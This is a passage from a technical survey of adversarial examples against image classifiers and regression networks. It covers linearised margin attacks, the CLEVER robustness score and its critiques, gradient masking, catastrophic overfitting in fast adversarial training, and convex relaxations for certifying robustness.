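| Projected gradient descent | Cross-entropy | Budget | Yes | Yes |
| DeepFool | Margin over the nearest rival | Label change | Yes | No |
| Targeted attacks | Margin over the target | Budget | Yes | Yes |
| Balda and colleagues' own | Margin over the runner-up | Budget | Yes | Yes |

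The December paper counts Carlini and Wagner's attack among those in the row for targeted attacks, but the programme does not reproduce it. The attack uses the same margin function as the programme, but it minimises the norm plus a weighted penalty and never solves a linearised problem.

### Keeping pixels in range

Neither closed form keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose the image in the example is x = (0.5, 0.05). The minimum-norm solution (−0.75, 0.75) then gives (−0.25, 0.80), which is not a valid image. According to Hein and Andriushchenko, the main attacks of the time clipped such values back into range. Clipping gives (0, 0.80), so the first pixel moves by only 0.5 instead of 0.75. The linearised margin is then 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.375 = 0.075, which is still positive, so the attack fails.

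Hein and Andriushchenko put the pixel limits into the programme instead:

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to m + g · δ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every pixel i

They solve this for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation. The problem is still convex. It no longer has a one-line solution, but it comes down to a search over a single number. For the maximum norm, that number is the perturbation's size t. Let r_i be the room that pixel i has in the useful direction, which is x_i if its gradient is positive and 1 − x_i if it is negative. A perturbation of size t can lower the linearised margin by at most

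F(t) = Σ_i |g_i| min(t, r_i)

This function is increasing and piecewise linear, and its slope drops each time a pixel reaches its limit. The algorithm sorts the limits r_i, goes through them in order to find the piece where F reaches m, and solves a linear equation for t on that piece. In the example, the limits are 0.5 and 0.95. Up to t = 0.5, both pixels move, the slope is 0.8, and the margin falls by 0.4. After that, only the second pixel moves and the slope is 0.5, so t must increase by another 0.4 to reduce the margin by the remaining 0.2. This gives t = 0.9, the perturbation (−0.5, 0.9) and the valid image (0, 0.95).

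The L2 solution moves each pixel by −λg_i, stops it at its limit, and raises λ until the constraint holds. For L1, the algorithm takes the pixel with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next largest, and stops partway through the last one it needs. All three versions take time proportional to d log d for d pixels, because sorting is the slowest part. The example comes out as follows:

| Norm | Without pixel limits | Size | With pixel limits | Size |
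|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (−0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | (−0.50, 0.90) | 0.90 |
| L2 | (−0.53, 0.88) | 1.029 | (−0.50, 0.90) | 1.030 |
| L1 | (0, 1.20) | 1.20 | (−0.42, 0.95) | 1.37 |

The last line of the printed algorithm for the maximum-norm version swaps the two sign cases, so implementations should follow the proof instead. As printed, the algorithm would return (0.5, −0.05) here and raise the margin to 0.775.

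For a linear classifier, the solution with pixel limits is the true smallest perturbation. Leaving the limits out makes this classifier look less robust than it is, because the smallest perturbation comes out as 0.75 instead of 0.9. If the evaluator clips afterwards and counts the failed attack as evidence of robustness, the classifier looks more robust than it is. The limits can also make the problem infeasible at every budget. The two pixels can lower the margin by at most 0.15 + 0.475 = 0.625, so if the margin were 0.65, no valid image would bring the linearised margin to zero.

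Because a network is not linear, the solution may fall short of its decision boundary or go past it. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore replace m in the constraint with a variable c and use binary search to find the value that puts the perturbed image on the real boundary. If the network in the example still classified the image correctly at t = 0.9, the search might settle on c = 0.615, for which t = 0.93. The search uses the gradient at the original image throughout, so it takes less computation than DeepFool, which computes new gradients after each step. However, it can only find boundary points along the path that this one gradient determines. This was good enough for Hein and Andriushchenko, who needed an upper bound on the smallest perturbation to see how far it lay above the lower bounds they had proved.

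### Fooling ratios on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Balda and colleagues tested the norm-constrained method in the maximum norm. They measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the network to misclassify. They used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units and LeNet-5 for MNIST, and Network in Network and a 40-layer DenseNet for CIFAR-10. The example commands in Balda, Behboodi and Mathar's code repository, *Generating Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming in tensorflow*, use 1,024 images per network, with largest budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 for the two MNIST networks and 0.03 and 0.01 for the two CIFAR-10 networks.

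They tried three versions of the method. Algorithm 1 takes one step to reduce the margin. Its iterative version takes n steps of size ε/n and computes a new gradient before each. Algorithm 2 saves computation by lowering the predicted class's score without comparing it with the other classes' scores, so a low score does not guarantee an error. For comparison, they ran the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool with at most 50 iterations, and random noise that moved every pixel up or down by ε. The December paper added projected gradient descent to the comparison.

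Algorithm 1 had higher fooling ratios than the fast gradient sign method, and Algorithm 2 roughly matched it. The iterative version of Algorithm 1 beat DeepFool and projected gradient descent. The iterative attacks did better than the single-step ones, though the difference was small on one of the two networks for each dataset.

Algorithm 1 and the fast gradient sign method use the same budget, norm and number of gradients, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the margin instead of the cross-entropy. The result agrees with the later, larger comparisons of losses in the previous section.

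The win over projected gradient descent means less, because the December paper defines that method unusually. Its version takes n steps of ε/n and uses a random offset only to compute the first gradient. The usual version starts from the random point, takes steps that can add up to more than ε, and returns to the allowed ball after each one. If a pixel's gradient changes sign halfway through, steps of ε/n only undo the earlier ones, and the pixel ends near its original value with most of its allowed change unused. Larger steps could carry it to the other side of that value. In his summary of the work, Balda Cañizares describes the results more modestly, as consistently among the top attacks and sometimes the best.

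### Two measures of robustness

The same experiments compare two measures of a network's robustness over a test set. The first, ρ_1, comes from the DeepFool paper and is the average ratio of the size of DeepFool's perturbation to the size of the image, ‖x‖. The second, ρ_2, is the average first-order distance, which Hein and Andriushchenko also derived, according to the thesis. The table gives both in the maximum norm, along with the smallest budget at which DeepFool fooled the network on more than 99% of images.

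| Network | Test error | ρ_1 | ρ_2 | Budget for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Balda and colleagues call the three measures coherent, and all three rank the four networks in the same order. This is weak evidence that ρ_2 can replace an attack, because any sensible measure would rank these MNIST networks above the CIFAR-10 ones. That leaves only one informative comparison per dataset.

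The values themselves agree much less well. On CIFAR-10, ρ_1 is three times ρ_2. Part of the difference arises because only ρ_1 is divided by ‖x‖, which in the maximum norm is the image's brightest pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this division raises ρ_1 unless the image has a fully white pixel. It could explain the whole factor of three only if the brightest pixel of a typical CIFAR-10 image were at about a third of full brightness, which is implausible. Most of the gap must therefore come from the distances themselves. Either the first-order distance is too short on these networks or DeepFool's perturbations are too long, and the averages do not show which.

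The results also depend on whether the scores f_k are probabilities or logits. The March paper defines them as class probabilities that sum to 1, and the December paper still describes them as representing probabilities. The repository's instructions don't specify which of the two the code linearises. The published numbers fit logits much better. Linearising the probabilities makes the first-order distance many times too long on confident inputs, as the previous section showed, and such inputs are common for well-trained MNIST networks. An average over these distances would be far above DeepFool's, but ρ_2 is below ρ_1 for all four networks.

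Balda and colleagues' account of Algorithm 2 makes more sense if f_y is a logit than if it is a probability. If f_y is a probability, its gradient is p_y times the gradient of log p_y, so the two gradients have the same signs. One maximum-norm step would then be identical to the fast gradient sign method for every correctly classified image, but Balda and colleagues treat the two as different methods with similar results.

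### Regression, where the linearised problem is hard

A regression network outputs numbers instead of a class. Examples are an autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a network that adds colour to a grey photograph. There is no decision boundary to cross, so the attacker tries to change the output as much as possible:

maximise ‖y − f(x + δ)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

where y is the correct output. The attacker usually does not know y. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* assumes that the network is nearly right, so y ≈ f(x), and linearises f with its Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. This leaves

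maximise ‖Jδ‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

The feasible set is convex, but the attacker maximises a convex function instead of minimising it, so a local optimum need not be global. How hard the problem is depends on the norm:

- For L2, the solution is ε times the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ, with either sign.
- For L1, it changes only the input whose column in J is longest, which is a single-pixel attack on a grey image.
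- For the maximum norm, the problem is NP-hard.

In the maximum norm, at least one best perturbation is at a corner of the box, where every input changes by +ε or −ε. The classification attack also ends at a corner, but its objective is linear, so the attacker can choose each sign separately. Here the best sign for one pixel depends on the signs of the others, because their effects on the output can reinforce or cancel each other. The December paper relates the task to MaxCut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups to maximise the number of links between them. A convex approximation over matrices exists, but its running time grows as the sixth power of the number of inputs.

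The paper instead uses a greedy method. It sorts the columns of J by length, gives the first a positive sign, and then gives each later column whichever sign gives the longer running total. This is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the longest total. For example, if three pixels have the columns (1, 0), (0.1, 0.9) and (−0.8, 0.4), the method chooses the signs +, + and −, for a total of (1.9, 0.5) with length 1.96. The signs +, − and − give (1.7, −1.3), with length 2.14.

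The difficulty disappears for an attack on one pixel of a colour image. The pixel has three values and therefore eight sign patterns, but reversing all the signs gives the same length, so an attacker needs to try only four.

Memory is another obstacle, because J has nearly 10¹² entries for an autoencoder on colour images of 680 × 480 pixels. The alternative is to linearise the squared error itself, which requires only one gradient and gives the same closed form as the classification attack. But if y = f(x), the error is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. The attack therefore has to compute the gradient at a random point near x.

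The regression experiments used an MNIST autoencoder, a CIFAR-10 autoencoder and a network that colourised STL-10 photographs, with results averaged over 20 images for each. The MNIST autoencoder removed random noise from one digit but not an adversarial perturbation. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood single-pixel attacks, but adversarial changes to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels damaged the output considerably more than random changes to the same number. Colourisation was the most fragile task. Repeated linearisation lowered the output's signal-to-noise ratio by more than 10 decibels, making the mean squared error more than ten times as large.

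## When the gradient gives the wrong distance, 2017 to 2026

An input can be unsafe even when the linearised problem is infeasible. In the one-dimensional ReLU network from the first section, for example, the first-order distance was about three times too long. Two other margins along a line, both starting from t = 0, show that the error can be unlimited in either direction.

The first margin is 1 − t². Its slope at t = 0 is zero, so the margin linearised there is 1 for every t, and the linearised problem is infeasible for every budget, even though the real margin reaches zero at t = 1. The approximation is still poor at t = 0.1, where the margin is 0.99 and the slope is −0.2. This gives a first-order distance of 4.95, but the boundary is only 0.9 away.

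The second margin is e^(−t), which is always positive, so no adversarial input exists. Its slope is minus its own value, so every linearisation reaches zero exactly one unit ahead. DeepFool would step to 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reached its iteration limit.

The attacker can easily detect the second error by running the classifier at the predicted crossing and seeing that the label has not changed. In the first error, the linearised problem is infeasible and returns no point to test, so an evaluator who counts the input as robust has no sign of the mistake.

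### A guarantee from all the gradients in a ball

Hein and Andriushchenko obtained a valid guarantee by replacing the gradient at the input with the largest gradient anywhere in a ball around it. For one rival class with margin m at x, let L(R) be the largest value of ‖∇m(x′)‖_* over all points x′ within distance R of x. No perturbation shorter than

α = max over R of min(R, m / L(R))

can make the rival win. With several rivals, the smallest value of m / L(R) counts.

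Each small step along the straight line from x to x + δ lowers the margin by at most L(R) times the step's length. The total decrease is therefore at most L(R)‖δ‖, which is less than m if ‖δ‖ is less than m / L(R). This proof uses only gradients inside the ball, so it covers no perturbation longer than R. A larger ball covers longer perturbations but may include steeper slopes, so the formula uses the R that gives the best bound.

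| Margin, starting at t = 0 | First-order distance | Guaranteed distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t² | infinite | 0.71 | 1 |
| e^(−t) | 1 | 0.57 | infinite |

For 1 − t², the steepest slope within R is 2R, so the guarantee is largest when R = 1/(2R). The guarantee is below the true distance in both rows. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its guarantee equals the true distance.

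L(R) is hard to compute because finding the largest gradient in a ball is another non-convex problem. An overestimate leaves the guarantee valid and only shortens the guaranteed distance, so Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper bounds on L(R). They did this for kernel machines, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU. In such a network, moving the input by at most R changes each hidden unit's input by at most R times the norm of that unit's weights. This limits how steep each unit can become, and the bound combines the units' worst cases.

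An older method bounds the network's steepness over all inputs by multiplying together a constant for each layer. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distances guaranteed by this global bound averaged between 13% and 69% of those guaranteed by the local bound, depending on how Hein and Andriushchenko trained the network. However, the computation for the local bound grows rapidly with depth, and they left tight bounds for deep networks as an open problem.

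### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the formula but estimated L(R) by sampling, which works for networks of any depth. They call the result the CLEVER score. For each image and rival class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the image, compute the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest dual norm.
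2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a highest possible value, and the fitted value serves as the estimate of L(R).
4. Divide the margin at the image by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

The third step relies on a theorem that the maximum of many independent samples can follow only three families of distributions in the limit. Weng and colleagues tested the fit statistically and failed to reject it for almost every image. But a good fit to the sampled maxima does not show that the samples included the steepest points.

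There is a geometric reason to doubt that they did. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. If the points are uniform in an L2 ball, as the paper specifies, the chance that a point for a CIFAR-10 image lies less than 99% of the radius from the centre is below one in a trillion. The samples therefore give slopes at a distance of about 5 from the image, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack on the paper's CIFAR-10 convolutional network found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.195.

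The average score on that network was 0.072, well below the attack's distance. But on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, had an L2 score greater than the distance to an adversarial example that the attack had already found. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. These scores can't be lower bounds, though Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small.

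Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The function rounds each pixel up to one of 255 levels per unit, which hardly affects the image. Because the function is flat between its jumps, every sampled gradient is zero and the CLEVER score is as high as it can be, although the network is as easy to fool as before. This is an example of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but following the gradients no longer finds them.

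The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions that jump. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which meet the theory's condition but are so narrow that the samples almost surely miss them. They would have to be extremely narrow, because for a CIFAR-10 image, 512,000 samples of 3,072 pixel values give about 1.6 billion chances to hit one, and a single hit would reveal an enormous slope. Goodfellow's other argument does not depend on narrow ramps. A computer rounds every number, so every function it evaluates is constant or moves in jumps, and the theory's condition never holds exactly. For example, rounding in saturated units can turn a gradient into zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

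In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (October 2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created CLEVER, reply that the score uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. They also argue that sampling many random points is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. They say CLEVER is intended for designers who know how their own network processes an image, and who can therefore run the staircase as usual but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients.

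They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients, and neither made the network look more robust. With the second-most-likely class as the target, the average score fell from 0.142 for the plain network to 0.102 with fewer brightness levels per colour and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

The reply also includes a second-order version of the guarantee. It uses the gradient norm b at the input itself and a bound a on the margin's curvature throughout the ball, which limits the fall in the margin to b‖δ‖ + a‖δ‖²/2. The guaranteed distance is then

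(−b + √(b² + 2am)) / a

or R, if that is smaller. For the margin 1 − t², b is 0 and a is 2, and the formula gives exactly 1. For e^(−t) it gives 0.63, a little better than 0.57. On a CIFAR-10 network, neither version was consistently better. The second-order score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the second-most-likely class, but for only 24% when the target was random. Both scores estimate the bound on a or L(R) by sampling, so neither is a proof.

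The reply works well for a masking layer that the evaluator knows about. It does not answer the objection about silent failures, because a network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, leaving no layer to replace. Masking also does not explain the Inception-v3 results, because that network had no defence.

### Seven of nine defences

Masking was common among published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for masking caused by the defence's own design.

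The paper distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step like the staircase or causes numerical errors. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence randomly changes the image or the network. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which makes the computation extremely deep.

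To get around shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. CLEVER's creators later adopted this method. For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For very deep computations, the attacker optimises over a different variable, chosen so that the repeated step has no effect and the gradient need not pass through it.

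With these changes, the attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, excluding any adversarial training that some of them added. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

The substitute gradients are approximations, but a successful attack is still valid because the attacker checks each image on the real model with its defence. When such an attack fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is robust or the approximation is poor.

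### Training that breaks the linearisation

Adversarial training, the defence that held up best in that study, trains a network on adversarial examples instead of ordinary images. Computing them with projected gradient descent takes many gradients per image, so researchers have tried a single linearised step instead. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that this can work but can also fail suddenly, which they call "catastrophic overfitting".

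They trained CIFAR-10 networks on examples from the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 8/255. Sometimes they started the step from a random point within the budget instead of the original image. They then tested each network with 50 steps of projected gradient descent from 10 random starts:

| Starting point | Step size | Training stopped early | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
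| Original image | 8/255 | No | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image | 8/255 | Yes | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random | 8/255 | No | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | No | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | No | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random | 16/255 | Yes | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Training with a random start took about 12 minutes. Training on seven-step examples with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached a robust accuracy of 50.69%.

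Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a network whose accuracy under projected gradient descent fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass through the training data, while its accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack would have thought that the network had become twice as robust.

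The one-step attack is exact if the loss has the same gradient throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by computing the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Its average, which they call gradient alignment, is 1 if the function is linear within the budget and about 0 if the gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 as the network failed. The network had learned to make the gradient at each image point in a harmless direction, which lowers the training loss just as real robustness would.

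Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied, because a sign step from the original image always ends at a corner of the allowed box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving the results of ten-step projected gradient descent to the corners. Networks trained on these examples were just as robust (50.64% robust accuracy against 50.48%), so variety does not explain the benefit. They propose that a random start helps because it makes the total perturbation shorter in L2, and a linearisation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A sign step of 7/255 with no random start, which has about the same average length, gave 45.35%, against 45.60% for the random start. This strongly supports their explanation. The explanation also fits the limits of the random start, which prevented failure up to a budget of 9/255 but left a robust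 accuracy of 0% at 10/255.

A very small network can fail in the same way. In a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, one filter became an edge detector, which amplifies noise. For a clean image, most of its units received slightly negative inputs and were inactive, but a little noise activated nearly half of them. The image therefore lay very close to many borders between linear regions, and the gradient at the image was valid in almost none of the surrounding box. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

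To prevent catastrophic overfitting, GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the failure at every CIFAR-10 budget tested, including 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with the plain one-step attack. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the failure also occurs with a single step of DeepFool, not only with the fast gradient sign method. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain one-step training as a baseline to see which newer methods overcome the problem.

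### Measuring local linearity

Gradient alignment compares directions. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, had earlier defined a measure of the linearisation's error in units of the loss ℓ:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x) · δ|

It follows directly that no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than |∇ℓ(x) · δ| + γ. If one defines γ for the margin instead of the loss, it also repairs the infeasibility theorem. No allowed perturbation changes the label if

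m > ε‖g‖_* + γ

where g is again the margin's gradient at the input. For the margin 1 − t² and a budget of 0.5, the gradient term is 0 and γ is 0.25, so the condition holds and the input really is safe. At a budget of 1, γ is 1 and the condition fails, as it should. The catch is that γ is the maximum of a non-concave function. Qin and colleagues searched for it with 50 gradient steps, which can miss the worst point and make γ too small. Their figures describe a network but prove nothing about it.

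On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the linearisation error γ was about 10 for networks trained on examples from one or two attack steps, and about 0.1 for networks trained with four or more. An error of 10 makes the linearisation useless, since guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

Qin and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on γ and on the change in loss that the gradient predicts. They compared these networks with others under three attacks of increasing strength. The weakest took 20 sign steps. The other two used differences between logits, and the strongest ran a separate search for each wrong class.

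| Training method, same architecture | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Penalty on γ | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack and last under the strongest. Its estimate falls by 8 points across the row, while the γ-penalised network's falls by 3. A nearly linear loss makes a weak attack's estimate more trustworthy, but it does not by itself make a model robust. A linear classifier's margin has a γ of zero, yet such classifiers can be very easy to fool.

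### Checks for a failed attack

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that researchers should treat gradient masking as a matter of degree and measure it routinely, much as they use validation accuracy to detect overfitting. Most checks in use are simpler. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
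- an attack without access to the model does better than one with full access;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger budget does not increase the success rate.

Mahmood and colleagues' ballot classifiers showed the last sign, since their measured robustness rose with the budget. Catastrophic overfitting does not show the first sign, because the one-step attack does far worse than the iterative one. An evaluator has to run the iterative attack to detect the overfitting.

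In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned such signs into six tests that a program can run. Each test comes with a suggested repair, though the last two repairs still need human judgement.

| Indicator | Condition | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Substitute a differentiable function when computing the gradient |
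| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is harmless | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
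| Transfer failure | The example fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss function |

The third failure is a programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the projected gradient descent code of the four most-used attack libraries.

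They re-tested seven defences on 100 images each. The table compares the original attacks with their repaired versions and with two versions of Croce and Hein's self-adjusting attack, one using the cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio:

| Defence | Original attack | Self-adjusting, cross-entropy | Self-adjusting, logits ratio | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
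| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither self-adjusting attack is reliable alone. The logits ratio succeeds completely on distillation, where the cross-entropy fails, but it leaves 68% accuracy on a defence that the cross-entropy reduces to 3%. The repaired attack is the best or within one point of the best in every row. Pintor and colleagues chose these defences because earlier work had shown most of the original evaluations to be wrong, so the table tests the repairs and does not show how often published results are wrong.

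They also applied the indicators to six well-regarded robust models. The unlimited attack failed on at least 2 of 10 images for each model, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because an attack that gets stuck far from the image has not necessarily missed an adversarial example within 8/255. Robey and colleagues' class-by-class search also later agreed closely with AutoAttack on leading CIFAR-10 models. An evaluation that triggers no indicator may still be unreliable, because, as Pintor and colleagues stress, a stronger attack may succeed.

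### Recent cases

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, re-examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. They attacked using the real gradients and those of two substitutes, the identity function and a network trained to imitate the compression. For each defence, they report the most effective attack. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, accuracy with one compression model was 16.30% in its ordinary setting and 34.50% in a setting that produces more realistic images. At 16/255, the figures were 4.10% and 7.98%. They argue that realism, rather than gradient masking, explains the difference.

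The substitutes are a sensible test for masking, but the attacks took only 10 steps unless the paper states otherwise. Pintor and colleagues give a 10-step evaluation as an example of an attack that had not converged. When they re-tested that defence with 100 steps, its robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. The realistic models are harder to attack in 10 steps, but it is less clear whether they would keep their advantage against a longer attack.

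Misleading gradients also affect research that isn't about defences. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the size of a network's decision boundary by sampling random points and using the fast gradient sign method to find which ones lie close to it. When they trained networks long past the point of lowest test loss, the gradient far from the boundary became so small that the computer often rounded it to zero, and the attack missed points it should have counted. This makes the boundary look smaller, which in their framework suggests a simpler network. They recommend a different attack for regions where the gradient is this small.

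Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, report that kernel machines are more robust than normally trained neural networks, by up to 40 percentage points in multiclass tasks. Masking may explain this result, because a Gaussian kernel's similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance, so both the scores and their gradients can be close to zero away from the training data. Deep neural rejection, one of the defences in the table above, also uses a Gaussian kernel, and Pintor and colleagues found that its nearly equal scores had weakened the attack that used the logits ratio.

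Yadav and colleagues therefore added an attack that uses only the model's outputs. This is a useful check because such an attack can step across the flat parts of a staircase-shaped function, but it has little information to use where the scores themselves hardly change. For Gaussian kernels and L2 perturbations, Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee provides a check that requires no attack, although they describe their bound for these models as not very tight.

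## Outer relaxations and what their solutions mean, late 2017 to 2026

Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee requires the steepest gradient anywhere in a ball, which is hard to bound tightly in a deep network. From late 2017, researchers instead sought certificates by enclosing every output the network can produce within the budget in a convex set and looking for the worst output in that set. If that output is correct, no adversarial example exists within the budget. A wrong worst output doesn't prove that one exists, because the set also contains outputs that no input within the budget produces.

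### The triangle around one ReLU

Suppose that the input a to a ReLU must lie between ℓ and u. If ℓ is at least zero, the output h equals a, and if u is at most zero, the output is zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is called unstable. Its graph then consists of two line segments, from (ℓ, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (u, u), and the smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners:

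h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The triangle is tallest at a = 0, where it allows any output from 0 to −uℓ/(u − ℓ). On [−1, 1], it allows an output of 0.5 for an input of 0, although the true output is 0. Halving the interval halves this error, so the accuracy of the relaxation depends heavily on how tight ℓ and u are.

A network with two pixels and one ReLU shows the consequence. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, analyse the function

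x_2 + ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

with both pixels between 0 and 1. It equals the larger of the two pixels, so it never exceeds 1. Let this be the rival's logit, and let the true class have a constant logit of 1.3. The classifier is then right on every image. The ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so at the image (1, 1) the triangle allows the ReLU to output 0.5 instead of 0. The relaxed rival scores 1.5 and wins. Anyone who runs the real network on (1, 1) gets a rival logit of 1 and a correct prediction.

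*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, so computing this maximum with a different network does not remove the error.

### A linear programme and its dual

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, put a triangle around every unstable unit of a network. For a target class t, they minimise z_y − z_t while requiring every pixel to stay within ε of its original value, every linear layer to satisfy its equations, and every ReLU to stay within its triangle or, if it is stable, on its line. This is a linear programme, and if its minimum is positive for every wrong class, the image has a certificate. Bastani and colleagues' programme has nearly the same form but keeps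 only one branch of each ReLU, which makes it a restriction rather than a relaxation.

The programme has a variable for every unit in the network, and solving it for each image and each wrong class would take far too long. Wong and Kolter use duality instead. Every feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid lower bound on the minimum, so a good feasible solution is enough for a proof, even if it isn't optimal.

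With one hidden layer, the bound can be derived without any theory of duality. The margin is then a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. A ReLU with a negative weight lowers the margin, so the worst case is a large output, and the upper edge of the triangle limits it. A ReLU with a positive weight raises the margin, so the worst case is a small output, and ReLU(a) ≥ αa holds for every α between 0 and 1. Replacing each unstable ReLU by the appropriate line leaves a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin. If this function has value b at the original image and gradient v, then every image within the budget has a margin of at least

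b − ε‖v‖₁

In a deeper network, the same replacement runs backwards from the output to the pixels. The calculation is almost the same as backpropagation, but an unstable unit multiplies the signal by a fraction instead of passing or blocking it. Maximising over all the α values gives the optimum of the linear programme. Wong and Kolter instead set each α to u/(u − ℓ), which makes the whole pass linear. They also use the method to find ℓ and u, one layer at a time.

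If no ReLU can switch within the budget, v is the margin's ordinary gradient and b is the margin. The bound is positive exactly when the budget is smaller than the first-order distance. When no ReLU can switch, the infeasibility theorem of Balda and colleagues is a real certificate.

In the one-dimensional network from the first section, the rival's logit is 0.5 · ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(−x), the true class's logit is 1, and the image is x = 0.1. With a budget of 0.5, x lies between −0.4 and 0.6, so the upper edges of the triangles are

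ReLU(x) ≤ 0.6(x + 0.4) and ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.4(0.6 − x)

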